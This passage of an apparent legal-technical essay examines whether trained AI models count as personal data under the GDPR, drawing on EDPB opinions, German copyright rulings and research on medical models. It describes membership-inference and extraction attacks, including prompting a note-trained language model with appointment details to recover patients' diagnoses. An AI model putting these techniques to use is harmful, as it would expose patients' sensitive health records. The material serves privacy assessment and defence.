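Hamburg's best point is the one about checking the output, and the EDPB has since accepted something similar. In an example from its draft anonymisation guidelines, someone uses a company's dataset to infer employees' salaries. The method gets one salary right with real confidence, but the user can't tell which one. The EDPB concludes that the method is not effective enough to count. An attacker who gets 100 plausible diagnoses from a model, one of them true, is in the same position.

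But an attacker doesn't always need the training data to check a diagnosis. A neighbour who knows that Maria Keller had surgery in February and went back to hospital two weeks later could compare the model's output with those facts. Hamburg's point about German criminal law is also of little help if someone in another country can run the downloaded weights on his own computer.

Other German regulators have taken a different position from Hamburg's. In October 2024 the authority in Baden-Württemberg noted that people may be identifiable from data coded as numbers, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The authority also said that AI providers must assess whether third parties could receive personal data as output. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), has said that language models can reproduce personal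 information from their training data word for word. These statements don't make every model personal data, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that a model holds only facts about language.

#### What Hamburg leaves under the GDPR

Hamburg's position is much less permissive than its headline suggests. A hospital needs a legal basis to train or fine-tune a language model on patient records, and must respect patients' rights while doing so. When a doctor types a patient's details into the finished system, the GDPR covers both the question and the answer. If a hospital's chatbot produces a false statement about Mia Müller, she can ask the hospital to tell her what information about her it holds in the inputs and outputs, to correct it and in some cases to delete it, but she cannot make these demands about the model itself.

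The practical difference is therefore limited to the file of weights. Under Hamburg's reading, a hospital could store that file on a server without processing personal data. Hamburg still advises organisations to add filters and other protections against extraction. The advice is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the claim that a model contains no personal data to extract.

Hamburg's argument also covers only language models. It doesn't establish whether a model that analyzes X-rays or predicts infections contains personal data, because such models need not use tokens.

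### Rights that nobody could exercise

A more practical objection is that treating weights as personal data would give people rights that nobody could honour. Suppose the three hospitals' model has a diabetes weight of 0.48, and a patient at Hospital B asks to see, correct or delete her data in it. Her record helped to produce the 0.48, but its contribution can't be separated from those of the 9,999 others. In a network with billions of weights, the hospital wouldn't know which ones to look at. On this view, the law can't have intended something so impractical, so weights can't be personal data.

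Veale and colleagues noticed that one patient's objection might stop a hospital from using a model for anybody. People can object to some uses of their personal data, and using a model arguably means consulting the data of everyone it was trained on at once. Veale and colleagues thought this outcome would probably be disproportionate, but that it was a possible reading of the law.

Nolte and colleagues answer that whether the law applies doesn't depend on how hard its duties are to meet. They would keep the definition of personal data broad and adapt the consequences, because a narrower definition would defeat the GDPR's aim of protecting people whatever the technology. This is the better reading of the text. Article 4 defines personal data as information relating to an identifiable person and doesn't mention how easily it can be erased. The objection is a reasonable argument for amending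 the law, and it may influence a judge who finds both readings plausible.

KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, suggest a position in between. They argue that memorising personal data is a form of processing that needs a legal justification even if nobody ever extracts the data, but that the harm becomes more serious as the data becomes easier to reach. On this view, a language model that has memorised a patient's notes raises a legal issue even on a locked server, and a much more serious one if the hospital publishes the model.

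### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

In September 2024 Ireland's regulator asked the EDPB whether a finished model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, noting that the national authorities had no common position. In December the EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that only some of these models are anonymous and that regulators have to examine each one.

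A model that a developer designed to give out personal data from its training set can't be anonymous. The EDPB's example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice so that it can imitate them. The infection model has a different purpose, which is to make predictions about new patients. A model of this kind is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

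- that somebody could extract the person's data directly from the model
- that somebody could obtain the data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident

Trained weights, like any other data, can count as anonymous if the likelihood of identifying someone from them is insignificant, even if it isn't zero. The regulator also has to consider what people who weren't meant to have the model could realistically do with it.

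This test contradicts Hamburg's claim that a language model's weights never relate to people, because the EDPB says a model's parameters may retain information from the original data in mathematical form. But the test is less strict than Nolte and colleagues suggest. They read the opinion as requiring that it be impossible to single people out, link their records or infer information about them, and as implying that most models are personal data. The EDPB says a model that fails one of those three criteria needs a thorough evaluation of the risks, and that most models are likely to need one, but it doesn't say how many would pass.

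The burden of proof falls on the developer. If a regulator can't confirm from the developer's documents that its measures worked, the regulator can find that the developer has broken the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance. The table lists the main things the EDPB tells regulators to check, with an example of each for the infection model.

| What regulators examine | An example for the infection model |
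|---|---|
| Choice and preparation of data | Whether the hospitals removed names and fields that the model doesn't need |
| Training method | Whether they used differential privacy, or regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting individual patients too closely |
| Limits on output | Whether the model reports a risk of "25%" or gives ten decimal places |
| Engineering checks | Whether anyone reviewed the code to confirm that the protections work as planned |
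| Tests against attacks | Whether the hospitals tried membership inference, model inversion and reconstruction |
| Documentation | Who ran the tests, how and with what results, and how much training data there was for each parameter |

None of these is decisive, but the amount of data per parameter is easy to calculate and quite informative. The infection model has three parameters, trained on 10,000 patients, so it has no room to store anybody's history. A language model with eight billion parameters trained on the same patients' notes would have 800,000 parameters for each patient. It could have memorised the notes, though the ratio doesn't prove that it did.

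The opinion doesn't discuss the special rules for health data, so it doesn't say which Article 9 exception would apply to a medical model that fails the test.

### Training with and without one patient

The draft anonymisation guidelines of July 2026 give regulators a more precise test of whether a model reveals something about one person. A model fails the guidelines' No Inference criterion if it supports an inference that is specific and meaningful. The EDPB calls an inference specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be able to affect that person's rights or interests and must come from their own data, not from general knowledge or facts about the wider population.

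Ideally, a hospital would trace how someone could draw the inference from the model. This is rarely possible with a large network, so the EDPB suggests a comparison. The hospital trains one model on all the records and another on the same records without Maria Keller's, then checks what each reveals about her. If both models support the same conclusion, it comes from the other patients' records. If only the first model supports it, it comes from her record, and that model relates to her.

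Suppose the infection model gives a patient like Maria Keller a 25.0% risk when the training data include her record and 24.9% when they don't. Both versions show that older patients with diabetes face a high risk, but they don't reveal whether Keller got an infection, so the model passes the test for her.

Suppose the hospitals fine-tune two versions of a language model on discharge notes, one with Maria Keller's note and one without it. They prompt each version 100 times to complete the sentence "Maria Keller came back on day 12 with". The version trained on her note produces "a wound infection" 90 times, and the other does so 3 times. The first version has learned her diagnosis from her note, and anyone who can use the model can find it out, so the model is not anonymous.

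This comparison also answers the objection to the drug-dose attack. The original model leaked something about a patient if it predicts her genetic marker much better than a model trained without her record. If both models predict it equally well, the prediction relies on ordinary medical knowledge.

Brännvall and colleagues point out that differential privacy limits this same difference between results with and without one person's data. With ε = 1, adding the discharge note could raise the rate of the revealing answer from 3% to at most about 8%, so it could not reach 90%. However, the guidelines don't mention differential privacy or set a threshold for how large a difference has to be to count.

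#### Running the comparison

Because a model has to pass for every patient, the hospital would have to retrain the infection model 10,000 times to check it completely, leaving out a different patient each time. This would take under six hours if each round of training takes two seconds, but more than 11 years for a network that takes ten hours to train. Training a network also usually involves some randomness, so two versions can differ by chance, and the hospital might have to repeat each comparison several times.

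In practice, a hospital can test a large model for leaks on only a sample of its patients. Brännvall and colleagues warn that the average result may hide the people at greatest risk, who are often unusual cases. In their example, a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, so a single flag among 1,000 training records may be a false alarm or a real leak of one patient's data. The hospital should therefore test its most unusual patients, such as the oldest or those with rare diseases.

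The hospitals also have to run the comparison before they delete the training records. After that, the EDPB lets them argue that someone could have drawn the same inference from general knowledge, but others can rebut this. Because the duty to limit storage conflicts with the need for evidence, the simplest solution is to test the model as soon as training ends.

### From a language model to a regression

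Under this test, the type of model makes a great difference.

It is easiest to argue that weights are not personal data when they come from a small regression, such as the infection model. These weights are close to ordinary statistics, because each one summarises a pattern across thousands of patients. Brännvall and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to release a logistic regression with a handful of weights. The hospital trained the model on several thousand patients with strong regularisation, and the model performs almost as well on new patients as on those in the training data. The hospital argues that these facts are enough to show that the weights are not personal data, and that it doesn't need to test the model by attacking it. Brännvall and colleagues leave the question open, but the argument seems reasonable if every weight reflects many patients.

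Even a regression can fail if one of its weights reflects a single patient. Suppose the hospitals add a yes-or-no field for a rare blood disorder, and only one of the 10,000 patients has it. The field is 0 for everyone else, so only her record can change its weight during training. If the weight starts at 0, it ends up positive if she got an infection and negative if she didn't. Anyone who knows that she has the disorder and had the operation can read her outcome from the weight's sign. Without her record, the weight would have stayed at 0, so the EDPB's comparison would reveal the problem. The hospitals could solve it by dropping the field.

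**Models that contain records** are an extreme case. A nearest-neighbour model predicts a new patient's outcome from the most similar past patients, so it has to store past patients' records. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups of patients, stores the records of those closest to the boundary. A hospital that shares either model is also sharing patient records, so Hamburg's argument about abstract mathematical patterns would not apply.

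**Image classifiers** differ in how much they reveal about individuals, depending on what their categories represent. In a face-recognition system, each category is a person. Veale and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers reconstructed faces from such a system well enough for skilled workers to pick the right person out of a line-up 95% of the time. In a model that sorts X-rays into "fracture" and "no fracture", each category covers thousands of people, so the same attack would probably produce a blurred mixture. The X-ray model also can't answer questions about a named patient. But a large network may memorise individual images, and somebody who already has a patient's X-ray could test whether it was in the training data.

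The claim that trained weights are not personal data is hardest to defend for large language models, especially after fine-tuning on clinical notes. These models can memorise and repeat text, and a user can ask about a patient by name. Nolte and colleagues say their argument also extends to models that combine images and text. A model trained on real radiology reports to write new ones would therefore raise much the same concerns, even though its input is an image.

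The amount that medical models actually reveal is a matter for experiments. The legal test determines only what those experiments have to show.

### Released weights and query services

Whether a model passes the test can also depend on who can use it. The EDPB's opinion says regulators may reach different conclusions about a model that anyone can download and one that only a company's employees can use. They may also accept less testing for the internal model, because fewer people could attack it and the company knows who they are.

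Anyone who has the published weights can run unlimited queries. If the hospitals keep the weights and offer a query service, they can require users to log in, limit the number of queries and return only "high risk" or "low risk". These limits give only partial protection. Brännvall and colleagues note that the best-established membership attacks use only a model's outputs, and that some succeed even when the service returns only labels. An attacker can also get around a per-user query limit by opening many accounts.

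The draft guidelines don't say whether a hospital that runs a query service should assess the weights or the answers. Assessing the answers makes sense for an outside user who could never reach the weights. But the hospital holds the weights, and the EDPB's opinion says that an evaluation should also consider direct access to the model. A hospital can't rely on its query limits if poor security would let a thief take the whole file of weights.

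The law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) argues that whether trained weights are personal data depends on who writes the prompts and can see the output. A clinic that uses the infection model and knows none of the 10,000 patients may well hold anonymous data. An insurer with its own files on half of them could run a membership test on each customer, so the same weights might be personal data for the insurer. If so, the weights would also be personal data for a clinic likely to pass them to the insurer, as with coded records.

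Whether weights are personal data can also change as attacks improve, and the hospitals can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. If they shut down a query service, users still keep the outputs they have already received. Brännvall and colleagues therefore suggest testing released weights against a stronger attacker than the hospitals expect, though this may not cover an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

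### Court rulings on memorised songs

Judges have examined memorisation most closely in copyright cases, which raise a similar question about whether a model contains the works it learned from.

The leading case is *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued over song lyrics in OpenAI's models. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that memorising the lyrics in a model and showing them to a user were both acts of reproduction under copyright law (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). Users could get the lyrics with simple prompts, such as asking for the text of a named song. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the lyrics were too long and complex for the output to match them by coincidence. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to point to specific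 data inside the model.

The court called the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" and said it did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail (translated in Taylor Wessing, 2025). TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* reports that the lyrics only had to become perceptible again with some probability, not every time. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the output, not only the users who typed the prompts, as CMS notes. The case is now before Munich's Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

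The same Munich court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026 in a case about six well-known German songs (The Munich Eye, *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*). It again found that a model that can reproduce a song contains a copy of it. The judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that this directly contradicts the English High Court, which, in Getty's case against Stability AI, had rejected the idea that an image model stores copies.

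Courts elsewhere have decided such cases without settling the question. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an American case about books, the judge considered memorisation only as a possible harm to the market and, as Taylor Wessing notes, did not analyse whether weights are copies. The EU's Court of Justice is considering *Like Company v Google*, a case about a chatbot's use of news articles. Advocate General Szpunar advised the court on 3 November that training a language model involves reproducing protected works (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). But he considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible. If the judges agree, they may decide the case without ruling on what a trained model contains.

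#### How far the rulings carry over

The Munich court's reasoning about format could carry over to the GDPR fairly easily. Copyright and data protection law both apply to information however it is encoded, and the court's comparison with JPEG and MP3 files closely resembles Nolte and colleagues' comparison. The rulings also weaken Hamburg's argument. The court found that a model can hold a specific text even though nobody can point to where it is. Users needed only an ordinary question to retrieve the text, whereas Hamburg had assumed that extraction typically takes a targeted attack.

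Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the judges in the GEMA case mistook an incidental effect of training for copying, and stretched the meaning of "reproduction" far beyond its purpose. If the appeal court agrees, the ruling will be much less useful in arguments about patient data. But under the GDPR it doesn't matter whether anyone copied something on purpose, so the objection has less force there.

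The facts apply to medical models less well than the reasoning does. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, and repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a text, whereas a discharge note may appear only once in a set of 10,000. A model's ability to reproduce a famous song is therefore poor evidence that a medical model can reproduce a patient's history.

The legal tests differ too, and the GDPR's is stricter in two respects. A copyright court can rule on six songs and ignore the rest of the training data, whereas a model is anonymous under the GDPR only if the risk of extracting personal data is insignificant for everyone whose data was used. Copyright also protects a writer's expression, so a model that reveals a diagnosis in new wording would probably copy nothing, yet it could still disclose personal data. The GDPR is more lenient in that it considers who could realistically extract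 the information and whether they could connect it to a person.

American copyright law may come closer to the GDPR's approach. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that American courts applying current law will most likely find that a model contains a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they consider this unsatisfying as policy. The result would then depend on the model and the work, much as the result of the EDPB's test depends on the model and the patient.

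## What can be recovered from a trained medical model

Under the EDPB's test, a model's anonymity depends on how likely someone is to obtain a patient's data from it. Researchers estimate this likelihood by attacking trained models. In studies from 2025 and 2026, some attacks did little better than guessing, while others made a model repeat passages of a patient's notes word for word.

### Three kinds of leakage

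Suppose a hospital trained a model on Maria Keller's records. An attacker could use the finished model to try to learn:

- whether her records were in the training data (membership inference)
- a fact about her that the attacker doesn't know, such as whether she has HIV (attribute inference)
- the records themselves, such as the wording of her discharge note (extraction)

Extraction leaves the clearest evidence, because a hospital can compare the output with the original note. Membership inference gives only statistical evidence that a patient's record was in the training data. Attribute inference is the hardest to prove, as KC and colleagues point out, because a good model also correctly predicts attributes of people whose records it never trained on.

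Membership inference works because models are often slightly more confident about records they trained on. Suppose an attacker has Keller's chest X-ray, and the hospital's model gives it a 97% chance of pneumonia. He trains his own reference models on similar X-rays and includes hers in half of them. If the models trained on her X-ray usually give it about 97% and the others about 88%, her X-ray was probably in the hospital's training data.

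This attacker already has the X-ray, so he learns nothing new about her lungs. But membership alone can reveal a diagnosis if everyone in the training data had the same disease. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. An employer who had someone's blood results and could show that the model was trained on them would learn that this person had cancer. By contrast, membership in the infection model's training data wouldn't reveal whether Keller got an infection.

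*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that attackers can rarely infer a further fact with certainty from a patient's membership. Suppose an attacker tests Keller's record with and without an infection, and the version with the infection looks like a training record. The match might come from the record of another woman of the same age with diabetes. The attacker could rule this out only if the data covered the whole population, and then membership would not be secret. This is a good argument about Keller's infection, but it doesn't apply to the cancer patient, whose membership is itself the sensitive fact.

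### Hits and false alarms

Researchers set a low false-alarm rate, which is the share of people outside the training data whom an attack wrongly flags, and then measure the hit rate among people inside it. They limit false alarms because an attack that flags everyone catches every training patient but doesn't distinguish them from anyone else. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) links this measure to the GDPR's "reasonably likely" standard, because the measure counts the people an attacker can identify with confidence.

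Suppose an insurer tests whether each of 100,000 customers was in a model's training data, and 1,000 of them were. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it wrongly flags 99 people. If the hit rate is 12.4%, it also flags 124 people correctly, so 56% of its flags are right. If the hit rate is 0.5%, it flags five people correctly, and about 5% of its flags are right.

Four other recent studies cover most of the remaining types of model a hospital might train. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) attacked chest X-ray classifiers. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) attacked encoders that turn heart recordings into numbers other software can use. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on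 doctors' notes. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts the next diagnosis, drug or laboratory code in a patient's record.

| Study | Training data | What the attacker had | Result | Most exposed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knolle and colleagues | Seven datasets of images, heart recordings and health records, with up to 201,213 patients | The patient's record and the model's prediction for it | Near-perfect success for a few patients; no hit rate for each patient | Those in small groups |
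| Askari and Golnari | Chest X-rays of 15,000 patients from each of two datasets | The X-rays, their diagnoses and the model's outputs | 0.5% to 12.4% hits with 0.1% false alarms | Those with unusual images |
| Wang and colleagues | Five public datasets of heart recordings | The recording and the encoder's outputs | 0% to 100% hits with 1% false alarms | Those in small datasets |
| Ronaghi and colleagues | 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients | Anything from age and job to part of the latest note | Long passages of notes and some diagnoses; no hit rate | Those with an abortion or HIV in their notes |
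| Tonekaboni and colleagues | MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of hospital records | Part of the patient's coded record | No significant sign of membership; no hit rate | Possibly those with very rare diagnoses |

### Most of the risk falls on a few patients

To measure the risk for each patient, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on each dataset, each time using a random half of the patients. Every patient was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the rest. On average, the attacks did little better than guessing, but in every dataset they almost always worked for a small group of patients.

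"Almost always" needs some care, because the study measures success for each patient by AUC, which here is the probability that a model trained on the patient's record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't. Knolle and colleagues describe an AUC of 0.95 or more as near-perfect. But if both sets of confidence scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.95 that wrongly flags 0.1% of the models not trained on the record would correctly flag only about 22% of the models that were. That is still 220 times the false-alarm rate, so a flag would be strong evidence that the patient's record was used in training.

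Larger models exposed more patients. On a dataset of skin images, no patient reached an AUC of 0.95 with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with a large one. The large model was also much better at diagnosis, so a hospital might have a reason to choose it. On chest X-rays, the largest models exposed more patients without diagnosing any better.

Patients from small groups were often overrepresented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency department data, records of patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, appeared in that 1% more than twice as often as expected, and records of Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected. In a set of mammograms from 19,429 women, images with findings suspicious of cancer appeared nearly 13 times as often as expected. The models trained on these mammograms predicted only breast density,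 and their training data did not identify which women had suspicious findings.

Askari and Golnari's results suggest that patients are exposed because they are unusual. They measured how easily a computer could read a patient's age, sex and race from the model's numerical representation of an X-ray, and found that this had almost no relation to how exposed the patient was. Removing most of that information did not change the leakage. A hospital therefore can't protect minority patients just by hiding their race from the model.

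In the same study, Askari and Golnari took existing image encoders and trained only a small final part on the patients' X-rays. With an encoder built for radiology, a linear final part leaked less than a small neural network, with a hit rate of 2.9% instead of 12.4%, and was just as accurate on new patients. The encoder's own training data had included the same X-ray collection, so both rates may be higher than they would be for a hospital whose records were not in that data.

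These attacks don't always require special access. Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, using a third public model as the reference. The attacks had modest AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. They may partly have told hospitals apart, because the people inside and outside the training data came from different hospitals. In the emergency department data, some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker knew little more than their age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

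Distributed training offers no protection here, because the attacks use only the finished model.

Wang and colleagues' hit rate of 100% is the most alarming figure in the table and also the least reliable. They compared patients in the training data with people from other datasets, whose recordings came from different devices, so the attack may only have recognised the device. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that linking a recording to a particular hospital is itself a privacy risk. Many of their hit rates are also simple fractions, such as one third and four sevenths, which suggests that some test groups contained only a handful of patients, too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate reliably.

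### Doctors' notes

Language models can leak much more than membership. Ronaghi and colleagues further trained an open nine-billion-parameter model on notes from 192 family practices, then prompted it to write a note about a patient, giving it different amounts of information.

The model's statements about sensitive diagnoses had close to chance accuracy when the prompt contained only the patient's age, sex, marital status, job and number of children. But when the prompt contained the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice, which a relative might see on an appointment reminder, the model copied at least one passage of 30 or more tokens from that patient's real notes in 96% of cases. These outputs drew on nearly three different notes on average, so details of one appointment gave access to records from several years of care.

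The model's output also revealed diagnoses. When it indicated that a patient had had an abortion, it was correct 98% of the time. However, about half of the test patients had had one, compared with 7.7% of patients in the training data. If the error rates were the same across all patients in the training data, about 80% of these outputs would be correct, which is still accurate enough to do serious harm.

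To check that the model wasn't guessing, Ronaghi and colleagues ran the same test on similar patients whose notes the model had never seen. The AUC for these patients was 0.29 lower for abortion and 0.32 lower for HIV. This is close to the comparison the EDPB asks for, with and without the patient's data, but it compares groups of people instead of retraining the model for each person.

About 36% of the copied text was unrevealing standard wording, such as "Negative for chest pain", and some passages appeared in thousands of patients' notes. But doctors copy text from one visit to the next, and more than a third of the passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, so a hospital can't assume its patients are safe just because each appears in the data only once.

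The study is close to a worst case. The notes still contained names, all the patients had at least one sensitive diagnosis, and the model had none of the further training that makes chatbots refuse requests. Removing names before training would make this attack harder, because the attacker could no longer use a name to find the right patient. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) also suggests that names deserve the most attention. In tests on German hospital records, including 26,306 discharge reports, fine-tuning sometimes made a model less likely to reveal dates and postcodes, but the risk for names persisted.

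### Why a failed attack proves little

Tonekaboni and colleagues found much less leakage. In a membership attack on 10,000 samples, they saw no significant difference between records inside and outside the training data. Given only basic facts such as age, the model predicted sensitive diagnoses little better than chance. It did better with the first 50 codes of a patient's record, but a doctor reading those codes could often make the same prediction. They were still concerned about two cases involving very rare codes.

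A 2021 study had a similar result. Researchers used simple methods to try to recover patients' names and conditions from a smaller language model trained on hospital notes, and found nothing meaningful. Applying that result to language models in general would have been badly misleading about the model that Ronaghi and colleagues built five years later.

Brännvall and colleagues argue that a failed attack is a measurement whose value depends on what the test could have detected. Their test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Even if the model leaks nothing, the test should flag one of 1,000 training patients on average, and it will flag three or more about 8% of the time. A hospital therefore needs at least four flags before the result stands out from chance.

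The hospital can then calculate how much leakage the test would miss. Even if the attack catches every exposed patient, the model must expose about seven patients for the test to have a 95% chance of getting four flags. If the attack catches half of them, the model must expose about 14, and if it catches one in ten, about 68. A test on all 10,000 patients in the three hospitals' pool can detect a lower rate of exposure, but it would need 16 flags, so it could easily miss ten exposed patients. The draft EDPB guidelines require the likelihood of identification to be insignificant for every individual, so a clean result from such a test can't show that a model meets that standard.

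Averages can also hide a patient at very high risk. In one experiment that Brännvall and colleagues cite, an attack detected 4% of all records with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but detected the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

The attack itself may be too weak to detect leakage. In Brännvall and colleagues' work, an attack on an image model identified 12.9% of training records with 64 reference models, but one version of it identified 2.7% with eight. Tonekaboni and colleagues used a simpler attack based on the model's own confidence, and they didn't train versions of the model without particular patients. Their result is some evidence against widespread leakage, but little evidence about the risk to the few patients who may be most exposed.

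According to Brännvall and colleagues, *A Critical Review* sets five conditions for a membership attack to be a real threat, including success against a model that doesn't overfit and a false-alarm rate near zero. None of the attacks it reviewed met all five. This is a fair warning against assuming that every attack that works in the laboratory is likely in practice. But it mainly concerns membership attacks, and the language model that copied patients' notes did so in response to an ordinary prompt.

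### What epsilon means for an attacker

Differential privacy avoids the problem of weak tests because its guarantee holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. For membership attacks, the guarantee caps the hit rate.

Suppose an attacker has a rule for deciding, from the finished model, whether to flag Maria Keller as a training patient. Her record can make a model that gets her flagged at most e^ε times as likely, plus the small allowance δ. Therefore:

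hit rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

The table shows the cap when the false-alarm rate is 0.1% and δ is negligible. Its last column covers a patient with three records when the guarantee protects only one record at a time. In the worst case, her total ε is the sum of the values for her three records.

| ε | Highest hit rate, one record | Highest hit rate, three records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 0.13% |
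| 1 | 0.27% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 40% |
| 4 | 5.5% | No useful cap |
| 8 | No useful cap | No useful cap |

With ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags 10 in 10,000 other patients can correctly identify at most 27 in 10,000 (0.27%) of the training patients. With ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules out nothing. At this false-alarm rate, the limit reaches 100% when ε is about 7.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate a minimum ε from an attack's results. Askari and Golnari's highest hit rate was 124 times the false-alarm rate, so that model's training could not have satisfied an ε below about 4.8.

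Medical studies have often used values of ε too high to guarantee much privacy. Sharma and colleagues' Swedish heart disease models, with totals of up to 250 and 10,000, are extreme cases. Knolle and colleagues tested several levels, including ε = 1, but chose their training settings at ε = 100. According to Brännvall and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST reports that values below 1 are considered reasonable. NIST also reports that many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and that values near the top of this range don't always protect people meaningfully.

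A patient's risk also depends on how many of their records are in the training data. Knolle and colleagues found that, at ε = 1, some patients' risk exceeded the limit the guarantee implied for a single record. They had expected this because many patients had contributed several records. The women in the mammogram dataset had about 18 images each, so protecting each image with ε = 1 could give a woman a total ε of 18, which puts no useful limit on her risk. The hospital therefore needs to calculate the guarantee per patient rather than per image.

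ε is an upper limit on leakage, so a model with a high ε may leak far less than the limit allows. In Knolle and colleagues' experiments, patients' risk fell as the protection became stronger, and the attacks mostly stayed within the calculated limits. Knolle and colleagues are optimistic that medical models can combine strong protection with good accuracy. Brännvall and colleagues cite other researchers who think that acceptable accuracy usually requires an ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee. The Swedish results fit the second view better.

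Even with a small ε, a model can still reveal that older people with diabetes often get infections, and anyone who knows Keller's age and condition can apply that to her. Her relatives' data can also reveal something about her, especially if it is genetic. If the hospital uses differential privacy only when further training an existing model, the guarantee doesn't cover the people whose data went into the original.

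### Tests for a real case

A regulator who had to decide whether a particular medical model is anonymous could ask the hospital for the following, most of which comes from Brännvall and colleagues' proposals:

1. **A description of the model.** This covers its type, its size, the number of patients and any differential privacy guarantee, with ε stated per patient. The hospital also compares the model's accuracy on training patients and new patients. A large gap is a sign of leakage, but a small gap doesn't rule it out.
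2. **A plan written before the test.** It names the attacks, the false-alarm rate and the result that would count as a failure. Someone independent of the developers should run the test, because a developer who tries several attacks can report only the most reassuring one.
3. **A fair comparison group.** The hospital sets aside a random group of patients before training. If it collects the group later or from another hospital, the test may detect differences between the groups instead of leakage. In eight published datasets of this kind, a method that never looked at the model beat the attacks that did.
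4. **A check that the test works.** The hospital adds invented patients with unusual records to the training data. If the attack catches only half of them, the number of real patients it could miss roughly doubles.
5. **Results for individual patients.** Knolle and colleagues' method needs about 200 versions of the model, however many patients there are. For a network that takes ten hours to train, this means 2,000 hours, or about four days on 20 machines, which is far quicker than retraining without each patient in turn.
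6. **Extraction tests for models that write text.** The hospital prompts the model with facts that a relative, colleague or billing clerk might know, and does the same for similar patients outside the training data.
7. **A report that states the uncertainty.** If a test of 1,000 patients produces one flag, the report should say that the model could still expose three or four of them, or more if the attack is weak.

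If the test finds exposed patients, deleting their records and retraining the model may expose other patients. Brännvall and colleagues describe an experiment in which removing the most exposed tenth of the records exposed others that had been safe. The hospital would therefore have to repeat the whole test on the new model.

The regulator still has to decide how much leakage is acceptable, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set a value for ε. Some models are easy to judge without one. The infection model is so small that the first item on the list might be enough to clear it. The language model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained would fail if it were open to the public, because somebody with an appointment reminder could use it to learn about a patient's abortion. A large X-ray network is harder to judge, since most of its patients may be quite safe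 while a few with rare conditions are not, and under the EDPB's standard the result depends on those few.

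## What follows if a model counts as patient data

Suppose Hospital A in Germany, B in Sweden and C in Ohio recruit seven more hospitals in the EU. The ten hire a vendor to fine-tune a language model on the discharge notes of 40,000 surgical patients, so that it can draft notes and warn doctors about likely infections. Tests then show that the model can repeat parts of some patients' notes, so the hospitals have to treat its weights as personal data.

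The group has three other problems. Maria Keller, here a patient of Hospital A, withdraws the consent A relied on and asks A to erase her data. Hospital D, one of the seven, finds that it had no legal basis for using its 4,000 patients' notes. The group has also already promised to publish the model's weights. If the model were anonymous, the first two problems would concern only the notes, and the GDPR would not restrict publishing the weights.

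### Erasure and access requests

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, A must delete the copy of Keller's note made for training unless it has another legal basis for keeping it. It can keep the note in her medical chart, which it has a separate duty to maintain. Her withdrawal doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. But A still stores weights that contain her data, and it needs a legal basis for storing them too.

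Article 17 has an exemption for scientific research if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Losing one note out of 40,000 would not seriously impair the research, but retraining the model for every request might. If 1% of patients asked for erasure each year and each retraining took three days, the 400 requests would take 1,200 days. But the exemption doesn't supply a legal basis for processing, so it is little help to A if consent was its only basis. It is more useful to B, which relies on the public interest.

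Keller could also ask for a copy of her data under Article 15. As KC and colleagues note, the model may hold no separate record of her to copy. She would learn nothing from the weights, and sending them to her might expose other patients. A more useful reply would confirm that her note was in the training data and report what the model produces when prompted with her details.

### A basis for each use

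The hospitals need a legal basis and an Article 9 exception for everything they do with the weights, including storing them. When a doctor at hospital A runs the model on a new patient, the care exception covers the new patient's data. It fits the data of the 40,000 earlier patients less well, because the doctor is using it to treat somebody else.

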